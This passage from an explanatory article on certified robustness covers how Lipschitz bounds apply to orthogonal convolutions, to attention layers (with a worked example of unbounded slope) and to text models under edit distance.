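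Layers designed to be orthogonal may also not be exactly orthogonal when computed. Lai and colleagues report that one popular type of orthogonal convolution uses a truncated series, which can push its Lipschitz constant above 1, and that another became numerically unstable in their tests. Their own formula needs no such approximation. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time. Brau and colleagues note that the validity of its bound therefore depends on rounding throughout training and certification.

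### Attention layers

The networks in the table do not use attention layers, which have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Such a layer multiplies tokens together to decide how much each one contributes to the output, and a small example shows how steep it can become. Suppose there are three tokens with the values q, s and −s, all the layer's weights are 1, and q is close to zero. The output for the first token is an average of q, s and −s with weights proportional to $e^{q^2}$, $e^{qs}$ and $e^{-qs}$. At q = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A slight increase in q shifts weight from −s to s, and the slope of the output is

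$$\frac{1+2s^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be any number, the slope has no upper limit.

Brau and colleagues describe several ways to change the layer. One replaces the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, which makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two tokens and not on their length. It also replaces layer normalisation, which rescales each token's values and magnifies tiny differences without limit when those values are nearly equal.

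According to Brau and colleagues, these changes have so far helped more with stabilising training than with certifying labels. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues instead replaced attention with pixel shifts and borrowed other features of modern transformers (networks built around attention). This allowed them to train 1-Lipschitz networks with billions of parameters, but it leaves open whether a network with attention could achieve similar certified accuracy.

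For text, a certificate also needs a different measure of distance, because an attacker changes whole characters or words instead of adding small amounts to pixel values. Brau and colleagues cite 2025 work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. A single run of the network then certifies how many edits an attacker can make without changing the label.
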